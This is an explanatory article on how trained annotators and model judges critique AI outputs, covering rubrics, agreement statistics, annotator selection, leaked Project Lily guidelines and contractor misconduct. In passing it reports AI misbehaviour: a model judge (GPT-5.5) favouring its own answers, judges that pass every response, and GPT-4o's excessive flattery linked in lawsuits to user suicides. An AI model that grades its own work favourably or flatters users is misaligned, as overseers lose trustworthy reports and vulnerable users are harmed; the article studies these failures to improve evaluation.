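# Behavioural critique of AI model outputs by trained annotators: methods, rubrics and limits

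## What behavioural critique is and how it is measured

A behavioural critique is a person's written or marked-up assessment of what is right or wrong in an artificial intelligence (AI) model's output or conduct, often with a score. Developers and researchers pay annotators to produce these critiques under written instructions. Most of the outputs they judge come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write prose and code, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Some annotators have no special background, while expert annotators have professional training in the subject they judge, such as a pharmacist who reviews answers about medicines. Many annotators work from a rubric, a written set of criteria for a good output.

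Behavioural critique exists because much of what a chatbot produces has no answer key. Writing a program that notices a missing warning in medical advice is much harder than writing one that checks a sum.

### One reply, six records

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are taking a cold remedy and asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. The chatbot answers, "An adult can take up to ten tablets in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses." The usual limit is eight tablets. The reply also fails to warn the user to check whether the cold remedy contains paracetamol, as many do. An annotator can record a judgement of this reply in at least six ways.

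| Form of judgment | What the annotator enters | Flaws a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | "Bad" | Neither |
| Preference between two replies | "Reply B is better" (B gives the limit as eight but also ignores the cold remedy) | The wrong number, at most |
| Score from 1 to 7 | 2 | Neither |
| Error span | The word "ten", marked as a major factual error | The wrong number |
| Written critique | "The limit is eight tablets, not ten. The reply also ignores the cold remedy, which may contain paracetamol." | Both |
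| Corrected version | "An adult can take up to eight tablets in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses. If the cold remedy contains paracetamol, do not take the two together." | Both, without the reasons |

Preferences are the standard data for training chatbots, but they leave out a good deal of information about the replies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the chosen reply in a pair need not be correct, only better than the alternative. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as mapping one output to a number, while a comparison only puts outputs in order. A preference between two dangerous replies is therefore recorded the same way as a preference between two good ones.

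Some projects ask annotators for more detail. For the public data set *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each pair of replies on a six-grade scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". They could also mark a pair as having no valid reply. Training often discards such detail. Early work at Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale but, according to the textbook, reduced them to a binary signal for the reward model. This model learns to predict which reply people prefer, and its predictions guide the chatbot's training.

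A score shows how bad a reply is but not why. Splitting it into dimensions helps only somewhat. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *HelpSteer3* that a low mark for factual correctness does not locate the mistake, which is an obstacle when the reply runs to thousands of words. Annotators can locate mistakes by marking error spans, which Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) define in *LLMs as Span Annotators* by a start position, an end position, a category and an optional reason. A project can then weight the categories by severity to calculate a total score. Kasner and colleagues concede that spans suit omissions badly. For example, a pharmacist would have no text to mark if a reply left out a warning about a cold remedy.

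Written critiques can cover both flaws, but they take longer to write. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA asked for critiques of 2 to 10 sentences, with a fixed opening that rates the reply from "not" to "perfectly" helpful, so that each critique contains a rating and the reasons for it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors review model-written code. The contractors took a median of about fifty minutes per critique. Other contractors then rated the critiques from 1 to 7 on points such as whether they missed a severe problem or included an imaginary one.

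A weakness of corrected versions is that they also reflect the editor's taste. Wang and colleagues gave the critiques to a separate pool of annotators and asked them to revise the replies accordingly. In the early rounds, many editors changed whatever they personally thought needed changing. Without the critique, a reader of the corrected text cannot tell necessary repairs from stylistic preferences.

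### What developers use critique for

The largest use of critique is as a training signal. Reward models are trained on preferences, as described above. Written critiques can also teach a model to criticise. Wang and colleagues used theirs to train one model to comment on a draft and another to revise the draft using those comments.

Whether a comment helps more than a bare verdict depends on what the critic knows. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at each task. In some of the experiments, the critics were language models rather than people. On one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for reasoning in specialist domains, no model solved more than about 14% of the tasks in independent attempts. With feedback after each failure, the best model solved 50%. Critiques written with access to the grading rubric tended to lead to far more repairs than those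 written without it. Part of that gain may come from what the rubric revealed about the expected answer rather than from the criticism itself.

Critique also helps developers decide whether to release a model. Before a launch, they estimate how often the model breaks a safety policy, refuses a harmless request or fails a task, based on replies labelled by annotators or an automated grader. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, write in *Balanced Accuracy* that these measurements feed directly into release decisions.

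Behavioural critique can also be used to check automated scores. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to re-read answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. In the three benchmarks with questions from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 supposed model errors to a faulty grader, question or answer key, and only four to the model. The sample came from questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. Benchmark faults are probably more common among such questions, so the proportion does not apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

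### Automated scores

An automated score is a verdict reached without a person reading the output. Its main appeal is low cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while the same judgment from a language model costs less than a cent. Automated scores come in three kinds.

Text metrics measure how closely an output resembles a text that a person wrote in advance. They are fast but don't account for meaning. In one problem that Ansari and colleagues reproduce, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the answer key had the equivalent expression (√6/18)P. The benchmark's metric, which counts the edits needed to turn one expression into the other, scored the model's answer zero.

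Software tests run a program the model wrote and compare its results with the expected ones. They are repeatable, and a failed test can return an error trace that gives a programmer a starting point for debugging. The tests cover only output that a computer can execute, and only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

Model judges are language models that a developer has prompted or trained to grade another model's output. They can grade replies one at a time or in pairs, with or without a reference answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes that model judges can also return an explanation and suggestions with the score. A model judge can therefore fill in every row of the table above, but whether its critique would cover the same points as a pharmacist's is an open question.

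A model judge's overall verdict can fail to reflect whether a revision fixed the fault that a critic flagged. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise flawed replies with and without seeing a user's complaint. Revisions made without the complaint fixed the fault less often, yet a model judge preferred them in most settings. The preference alone does not show whether the judge missed the fault or valued other qualities in the text.

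### Recall, precision and kappa

To find out how good a judge is, whether human or automated, researchers compare its verdicts with a reference judgment, the verdict that they treat as correct. The plainest measure is the share of outputs on which the two agree. Recall is the share of real faults that the judge finds. Precision is the share of its reported faults that are real. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

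kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 replies, 20 are bad. One judge approves all 1,000. Another catches 10 of the bad replies but also wrongly flags 10 good ones.

| | All-pass judge | Flagging judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies caught | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
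| Good replies wrongly flagged | 0 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Agreement with the reference | 98% | 98% |
| Recall | 0% | 50% |
| Precision | Undefined (no flags) | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | About 0.49 |

In the reference, 98% of the replies are rated good. The all-pass judge approves 100%, so chance alone yields 98% agreement and kappa is zero. The flagging judge approves 98% and flags 2%, so chance agreement is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A judge that finds no faults can therefore still show high agreement with the reference, especially when faults are rare, as they usually are with a good model.

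The all-pass judge also occurs in practice. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked language models to write prediction software for settings such as child welfare, and used a model judge to grade the results. One criterion was whether the explanation described the code faithfully. On a sample of 105 responses, the judge agreed with an author's labels in 102 cases, but kappa was 0.000 because the judge passed every response and missed all three inaccuracies the author found. On another criterion, whether the code estimated the right quantity, agreement was 104 of 105 and kappa was 0.947. Three faults are too few to estimate the judge's recall, but they show that the 97% agreement was not evidence that the judge could detect unfaithful explanations.

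*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found the same leniency on a larger scale. The study tested 14 language models as judges of comments on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, overall accuracy still looked high. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

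Choosing a judge by its accuracy can therefore mean choosing the worse one. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 replies violate a policy. One judge is 90% accurate and misses 36 of the violations. Another is 85% accurate and misses only 20, but raises more false alarms. Which judge is better depends on the purpose. For comparing models, Collot and colleagues give a rule based on the share *r* of bad replies that a judge catches and the share *f* of good replies that it wrongly flags. The measured difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by (*r* − *f*). For the flagging judge above, that factor is about 0.49, so a true gap of two percentage points would be measured as about one. For the all-pass judge the factor is zero, because it finds no violations in any model's replies.

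Kappa also needs to be used carefully. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 model judges, 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The flagging judge has almost the same kappa with 98% agreement, so the same agreement rate can mean very different things on different material. Kappa can also fall close to zero when one label dominates, even if the raters rarely differ. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore omits kappa and reports alternative coefficients. Collot and colleagues object to kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, when the aim is accuracy against the truth.

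An average can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three model judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges' agreement with a human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria.

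Kappa does not work for error spans because it requires a fixed list of items to label, whereas annotators may mark any stretch of text. Kasner and colleagues instead compute precision and recall from the number of characters that both annotators marked.

### The problem of the reference judgment

In the worked case, the 20 bad replies were bad by stipulation. In a real study, an expert has to identify the bad replies and can be wrong. If the flagging judge's ten false alarms were real faults that the expert had overlooked, the judge's precision would be 100% rather than 50%, and its recall would be 20 out of 30. A reader could not detect the expert's errors from the original figures.

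Something similar happened in physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems with solutions by specialists. They first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra as wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, the model's answer was right in every one of these cases. Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of the 50 questions in a benchmark on condensed matter theory, but experts first had to repair the question or its answer for 29 of them.

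Expert judgment is often the only reference for the tone of a reply or the relevance of a warning, whereas a physics derivation can be redone. A study that treats this judgment as correct cannot also test it. Chehbouni and colleagues describe the problem using measurement theory, which separates reliability (the same verdict on repetition) from validity (a verdict about the right thing). Annotators who all overlook the same omission are reliable but mistaken. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found undefined criteria and vague instructions, and they argue that a model judge's correlation with such judgments proves little. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds that human annotators also have biases, including deference to authority.

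Direct evidence shows that annotators make mistakes. Kasner and colleagues re-read 108 error annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task and judged only 45.3% of the annotations fully correct, though that figure depends on the researchers' own judgment.

The choice of reference also determines which rater is counted as wrong when two disagree. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) treats specialist physicians as the gold standard and reports that model judges generally picked the same best system as the physicians but ranked the others differently. One judge, GPT-5.5, markedly favoured its own answers, which is an independent reason to side with the physicians over it. For the other judges, we cannot tell from the rankings alone who was right.

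Researchers have several partial ways round the difficulty:

- Working documents and workers' accounts show what annotators had to do and in what conditions, which bears on how far to trust their verdicts.
- Training experiments compare the critiques of people with and without instruction or expertise.
- Audits of rubrics check whether the written criteria cover the faults that experts care about.
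- Agreement studies give the same output to several experts, whose conflicting verdicts expose either a mistake or an unclear criterion.
- Experiments with known errors use planted faults, so that the researchers know in advance what a reviewer should find.
- Side-by-side comparisons collect expert and automated verdicts on the same outputs and examine the cases in which they differ.
- A documented product failure, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, allows a comparison of verdicts from before the release with what happened after it.

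## How annotators are selected, instructed and checked

When researchers treat annotators' verdicts as correct, their results depend on who the annotators are and what instructions they follow. A thorough project goes through these steps:

1. The team recruits candidates with the background it wants.
2. It writes guidelines with worked examples and tests the candidates on items that it has already judged itself.
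3. In a pilot round, several annotators judge the same small sample and discuss where they disagree. The team then revises the guidelines.
4. During the main work, the team mixes in check items with known answers, without revealing which ones they are.
5. Senior annotators re-read some of the critiques. Where disagreements remain, one of them decides, which is called adjudication.

### Recruitment and the qualification test

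OpenAI used an early form of this process for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. It chose about 40 contractors, partly through a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model replies, and OpenAI compared their answers with its researchers' own. The researchers also graded replies that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. The test favoured people who agreed with the researchers, so the researchers' views became part of the standard.

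In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) put more weight on professional experience. Their benchmark, POLLUX, tests how well models handle tasks in Russian, from legal documents to sonnets. Candidate annotators needed a relevant education, practical experience in the field and some familiarity with language models. The team looked for people such as working journalists, screenwriters, university lecturers and lawyers.

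After training, the candidates took an exam. A supervisor for each field prepared the tasks, with reference answers and comments for every criterion. To pass, candidates needed a match of at least 0.7 with the reference answers. If a candidate's score differed from the reference, the supervisor read the candidate's comment to see how much they really disagreed.

The comments are important because a candidate can give the right score for the wrong reason. The paracetamol reply, for example, states a wrong limit and omits a warning. One candidate might give it the expected low score because it is too short, and miss both faults. Another might name both faults but score the reply a point too high. The second candidate is probably the better reviewer, even though the first gets the better exam result.

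Kasner and colleagues recruited crowdworkers for their study of error spans through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. Candidates had to be native English speakers with more than 100 earlier submissions and an approval rate above 99%. They completed a tutorial and then marked the errors in five texts that the researchers had already annotated. They needed an F1 score above 0.5 to pass. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. A candidate with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.7 would just pass, with 0.51. Of the 230 people who took the test, 50 passed, and 45 of those accepted the main work.

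The pass mark was higher than the researchers' agreement with one another. When seven of them annotated the same twelve texts, their average F1 was 0.444. The team picked the test texts by hand from these twelve, so those texts may have been clearer than the rest. Even so, some candidates may have failed because they read a text differently, not because they were careless. A qualification test can screen out people who ignore the instructions, but it can't show that those who pass annotate correctly. By the researchers' count, the qualified workers still made many mistakes.

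### Guidelines and pilot rounds

Annotators need to see definitions applied, especially in borderline cases. Martynov and colleagues collected sample texts for every criterion in POLLUX. Some were plainly good or bad, and the team wrote short notes on how to reason about those without an obvious score.

The POLLUX team also had annotators read a selection of model-written texts before scoring anything for creativity, so that they would recognise clichés common in such writing. The team had gathered 720 outputs from 20 models and found stock images in them, such as "whitened knuckles". An annotator who has seen that phrase in only one story may mistake it for an original detail.

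Guidelines also take several attempts to write. Kasner and colleagues started with error categories from earlier studies and revised them in rounds, ending with six: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. Their definition of "misleading" covers statements that are technically true but leave out important information, so annotators can record some omissions, but only those they can attach to a statement in the text.

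A pilot round exposes gaps in the guidelines before annotators apply different standards to hundreds of replies. Suppose two pharmacists score a corrected version of the paracetamol reply, which gives the limit as eight tablets but still ignores the cold remedy. One pharmacist gives it 6 out of 7 because everything in it is true. The other gives it 2 because the user could take a double dose. They disagree only about how much a missing warning should count. After discussing it, the team could add a rule that a missing warning is a major fault if the user has mentioned the other medicine.

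Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) ran such a pilot for *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* before judging how AI tutors respond to pupils' mistakes in mathematics. They avoided crowdwork platforms so they could train the annotators closely, with an interactive document and spoken instructions. Four annotators then each entered 544 labels, rating the tutors' responses in the same eight dialogues on eight dimensions, such as whether the tutor located the mistake or gave away the answer. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.65, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement.

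The four annotators in the study by Maurya and colleagues reviewed the guidelines, and none found a missing or redundant dimension. But all four held postgraduate degrees in computer science, and the study did not require teaching experience. Maurya and colleagues argue that an understanding of school mathematics and the viewpoint of a potential user were sufficient. This is reasonable for judging whether a response gives away the answer, but less convincing for checking whether the list of dimensions is complete, since an experienced teacher might have noticed something the annotators did not.

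### Checks during the main work

Detailed expert critique takes a long time. In POLLUX, annotators judged each reply on about 16 criteria and wrote a reason for every score. They averaged 3.1 minutes per criterion and 50 minutes per reply, about as long as OpenAI's contractors needed to critique a piece of code. The final data set of 467,751 scores took 24,447 hours.

The shortage of qualified people limited how far the experts could check each other. Only two experts judged each specialist criterion, compared with three to five people for general ones such as usefulness. Martynov and colleagues report no agreement figures by task for programming and science problems because they had too few specialists for their work to overlap.

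In about 15,300 cases, or one in ten, a pair of annotators disagreed. Martynov and colleagues averaged the scores in these cases rather than adjudicating them. On the three-point scale that POLLUX uses for most criteria, a 0 for "inadequate" and a 2 for "excellent" average to a 1 for "acceptable", a score that neither expert gave. Removing the disputed cases did not change the models' ranking, so averaging did little harm for that purpose, but a developer who wants to repair a particular reply still needs to know which expert was right.

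Kasner and colleagues did not adjudicate disagreements either. A second annotator read 475 of their 1,200 texts, which let them measure agreement, but they used the first annotator's marks as the reference in the other experiments. To monitor the quality of each worker's annotations during the main task, they included 7 texts they had annotated themselves in each batch of 32.

Seven check items in a single batch are too few to judge an annotator. Suppose annotators pick the better of two replies, and each batch contains seven pairs with a known answer. Someone who chooses at random will get at least six right in about 6% of batches, so a pass mark of six catches most random choosers, but an honest annotator who is right 85% of the time will miss that mark in about 28% of batches. Over ten batches, the two are easy to tell apart, because the random chooser will average 35 correct answers out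 of 70 and the honest annotator about 60.

Check items also need answers that nobody would seriously dispute. A team can easily plant a reply that gives the wrong dose, but it is harder to plant one that is slightly too flattering, since reasonable annotators may disagree about how much flattery is too much.

### Inside Project Lily

The published studies above come from research teams with dozens of annotators. One of the few detailed descriptions of larger commercial work comes from a leak. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the technology news site 404 Media, that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the chatbot's replies. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some of the conversations.

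A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's conversation. The username does not appear, but the task sometimes includes a summary of what the user has previously used ChatGPT for. The reviewer writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* gives the scale as one to seven. Because reviewers record the user's intent first, a supervisor can see whether two reviewers who scored a reply differently disagreed about the reply or had understood the request differently.

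Much of the critique concerns ChatGPT's manner. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, reviewers mark down flattery, patronising tones, excessive emojis, "AI-speak" and claims to human experience. ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like." Flattery is a known problem, and several lawsuits allege that excessive flattery by an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides.

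Reviewers escalate conversations that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. Although one of the guides includes accurate assistance in its description of an excellent response, reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes. Tom's Hardware infers from this that at least one other team checks accuracy. A high rating from Project Lily is therefore weak evidence that a reply is true. In the paracetamol example, a reviewer who didn't know the limit might praise the reply's plain tone and not notice that ten tablets is too many.

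One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. Revising guidelines is normal in a pilot round, but during the main work, two reviewers may score the same reply differently because they read different versions. If OpenAI pools ratings from before and after a change in the guidelines without accounting for it, some of the apparent disagreement between reviewers will come from that change.

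OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and can remove too much, especially from short texts. Removing too much could affect the critique, since a reviewer may lose a detail that explains what the user wanted. Cox also asked where OpenAI had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer at first, but after publication it pointed to a help page on human review.

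Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company limits this to users who have opted in, and that it says it removes account identifiers first.

The leaked guides are good evidence of what reviewers were supposed to do when the guides were written. They don't show how closely reviewers followed them, or whether ChatGPT improved as a result. The complaint about shifting guidelines comes from one anonymous person, and Cox invited reviewers to get in touch, which may attract people with grievances. To protect sources, Cox did not quote the conversations, so readers cannot compare a critique with the reply it concerns. The articles by Constantin, Tom's Hardware and IBTimes Australia draw on Cox's reporting and do not independently confirm it. The companies' replies confirm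 some basic facts, including that people review chats and that personal details can get past the filter.

### Critiques written by AI

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox spoke to three contractors, two of whom said that people had been fired or removed for using AI. One of the contractors admitted doing so and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. An internal document Cox obtained showed that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors.

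Annotators who secretly use a chatbot to produce their verdicts undermine the purpose of paying people for critique. Suppose a developer tests a model judge against 1,000 human verdicts, but contractors got 300 of them from a chatbot. For those 300, the developer is comparing one model with another. If both models miss the same kind of fault, the judge will appear more accurate than it is.

OpenAI's projects rely on some contractors to review the work of others and catch those who use AI. Reviewers may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero because, according to their instructions, "they are not reliable". They may not use AI themselves either, including Grammarly and automatic translation. Instead, they look for an overall pattern of signs, such as repeated words, heavy use of em dashes and very quick completion. They must not tell the annotator what made them suspicious, because that would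 make AI use easier to hide.

The secrecy makes sense, but an innocent annotator who works fast or often uses em dashes cannot answer an accusation without knowing its basis. One contractor said that colleagues often post examples on Slack and ask whether they are AI, and that "usually the answer is yes". Those are other contractors' judgements of examples that already looked suspicious, so we can't infer from them how often reviewers are right or how much AI-written work they miss.

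Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI systems. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so, and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. These tools need not conflict with the ban on AI detectors, since they could look for other signs, such as implausible working times, but Mercor did not describe them. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, OpenAI did not give a detailed public reply in Cox's article.

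The dismissals and Mercor's statement show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean one in a hundred or one in ten.

### Deliberate bad ratings

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. They said that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse," but doubted that their choices made much difference because hundreds of others were rating replies too.

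Deliberately false annotations can do more harm when fewer people judge each reply. If 100 people compare the same two replies and five deliberately choose the worse one, the other 95 easily outvote them, but most projects cannot afford 100 readers for each reply. About 60% of the texts that Kasner and colleagues used had a single annotator, so no other annotation would have contradicted a deliberately false one. With two annotators, as for the specialist criteria in POLLUX, a saboteur can create a disagreement, and there is no majority to outvote them.

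Check items would probably expose an annotator who always chose the worst answer, but one who does so only occasionally is much harder to distinguish from an honest annotator who makes mistakes. Requiring a written critique makes sabotage more laborious because the saboteur has to invent a reason for the bad verdict. A senior annotator can then compare that reason with the reply. The account of deliberate bad ratings comes from one unnamed person, so it shows that they are possible but not that they are common.

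### Pay and working conditions

Pay varies widely with the annotator's expertise and employer. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes AI companies' demand for doctors, litigators, air traffic controllers and wine hobbyists. Much of the work resembles teaching or editing. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week on roles with Mercor, checks chatbots' stories for weak structure, thin characters and clunky transitions.

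| Work | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Expert annotation for POLLUX | $10.73 on average | Martynov and colleagues |
| Marking error spans through Prolific | £10.70 on average | Kasner and colleagues |
| Project Lily | More than $50 | IBTimes Australia |
| Generalist work through Mercor | $50 | CBS News |
| AI training jobs through Mercor | $105 on average | CBS News |
| Psychiatry work through Mercor | Up to $350 | CBS News |

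The figures come from different countries and kinds of work, so they are weak evidence of who is fairly paid, but they help explain why projects limit second opinions. POLLUX cost about $262,000 in wages. The same hours at Mercor's average rate would cost almost $2.6 million, and adding a third expert for every specialist criterion would raise the cost considerably.

Conditions are often worse than the higher pay rates suggest. Futurism describes a large remote workforce that is typically overworked and underpaid, often in countries such as the Philippines, Pakistan, Kenya and India. Many annotators also have to read hate speech and violent material. Leaked safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that supplies annotators to AI developers, cover both, along with medical advice and sexual content.

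Fatigue and time pressure could lower the quality of critique, particularly for omissions, which annotators find only if they stop to think about what a reply should have contained. Even the better-paid work can be dull. The Project Lily reviewer called it "very rote", and the contractor who admitted using AI felt "no joy in the work". Neither remark proves that boredom or haste caused bad critiques, and higher pay alone might not prevent bad critiques.

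Outsiders have few ways to learn how annotators are selected, instructed and checked. Annotators must sign non-disclosure agreements, and CBS News found that job postings typically do not name the AI developer that is hiring.

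## Whether training and expertise improve critique

A qualification test selects people who already judge to a project's standard. Training is meant to bring other people up to that standard, and most project teams assume that experts start closer to it. Researchers can test both assumptions by comparing trained with untrained people, or experts with novices, on the same material. Few of these experiments involve critiques of language models, so much of the evidence comes from the related tasks of appraising employees and telling AI text from human writing.

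"Expert" can also mean different things. A pharmacist who sees that ten paracetamol tablets are too many has subject knowledge, as does a professional translator who catches a mistranslation that a crowdworker misses. An annotator who remembers how the project scores a missing warning, and scores it the same way every time, has practice at annotation. Someone who has read hundreds of chatbot replies may be familiar with how models fail, and so check whether a reply took account of a cold remedy the user mentioned. A person can have one of these types of expertise without the others, and many studies vary two at once.

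### Frame-of-reference training

The best evidence on training comes from personnel psychology, where researchers study how people rate employees. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains each dimension of performance and describes behaviour that deserves a high, medium or low score. The raters then watch a video of someone at work, score it and compare their scores. Finally, the trainer gives the experts' scores and explains them. A session can take as little as 45 minutes. It resembles the pilot round of an annotation project, except that experts have already fixed the standard, which a pilot round can still change.

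Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that frame-of-reference training makes raters more accurate. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed four kinds of rater training, including this one. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the review of frame-of-reference training with over four times as many studies. The gain in accuracy was 0.83 standard deviations in the first analysis and 0.50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second. Roch and colleagues suggest that the estimates differ because of the sample sizes, the number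 of results and the measures of accuracy. The second estimate is probably the better guide because it rests on far more evidence.

The size of the gain also depends on how accuracy is measured. Roch and colleagues found one of the largest improvements in differential accuracy, which is how closely a rater's scores for different people rise and fall with experts' scores. An annotator who ranks replies correctly but scores them all a point too high would do well on this measure. Such scores are good enough for comparing two models, but not for deciding whether a reply is safe to release.

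Warning raters about common biases seems to help less than training them to rate accurately. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to accuracy training, error training, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Accuracy training made the ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the scores on others, but did not make the ratings more accurate. An annotation guideline that only tells people not to favour long replies may have a similar weakness, since it warns against one error without explaining how to score correctly.

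Rosales Sánchez and colleagues also ran an experiment with 85 students. They put 17 in an untrained control group and gave the others one of three kinds of training or all three combined. The students with the combined training gave an employee's work the ratings closest to the experts'. But on a test of which events had occurred in a short film, students improved each time they took it, whatever training they had received. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the training with an improvement that came from repetition. The groups had only 15 to 19 members each, and students joined them according to when they were free rather than at random, which weakens the comparison.

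All these studies define accuracy as closeness to expert scores, so this kind of training passes on the experts' blind spots as well as their knowledge.

### Learning to recognise AI writing

Asking people whether a human or a model wrote a text is a convenient test of whether they can learn how models write, because the researchers know the right answer. Identifying the source is not a critique of the text, though, since machine writing can be excellent.

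Before ChatGPT existed, Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowdworkers to judge stories, news articles and recipes. People had written some of the texts and GPT-3, an early language model, had written the others. Each worker judged five texts. Untrained workers were right 49.9% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The researchers then gave 1,170 other workers one of three short trainings:

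- Instructions told the workers to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- Examples let them practise on three texts, with the correct answer and an explanation after each.
- Comparisons showed them each practice text beside one from the opposite source, with the same explanations.

Accuracy rose to 52% with instructions, 55% with examples and 53% with comparisons. Only the gain from examples was statistically significant overall, and it was not significant within any single type of text.

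The examples barely improved the workers' verdicts but had a larger effect on their reasons. In samples of 150 comments, the share of remarks about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47% to 33%. Untrained workers had often cited the same feature, such as formality, as evidence for opposite conclusions. A developer who wants written critiques might value the shift towards content. But remarks about content can also be wrong, and agreement between workers stayed very low.

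Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got a very different result. They first tested whether five freelancers could identify the AI-generated articles in a set of 60, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four did not use chatbots or used them only for things other than writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth freelancer's, and all did about as well.

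On average, the five heavy users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones. The other four caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 51.7%, yet they were nearly as confident. Nobody received training or feedback. Over five rounds, which included other models and attempts to disguise the AI text, the heavy users' majority vote was right on 299 of 300 articles.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the difference. The researchers showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and told a randomly chosen group the right answer after each pair.

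| | Clark and colleagues | Milička and colleagues | Russell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o (first round) |
| Material | Single passages, cut soon after 100 words | Pairs of passages of about 100 words | Single articles of under 1,000 words |
| What the better group had | Three practice texts with answers | The answer after each pair, for 17 scored pairs | Frequent use of chatbots for writing |
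| Correct without it | 50% | 55% | About 53% |
| Correct with it | 55% | 65% | About 94% |

A change of model cannot account for most of the gap, because the novices in Russell's study were close to chance on the same GPT-4o articles that the heavy users recognised. GPT-4o overuses certain words, such as "crucial" and "testament", but that only helps readers who know which words to look for, and the novices treated any fancy word as a sign of AI.

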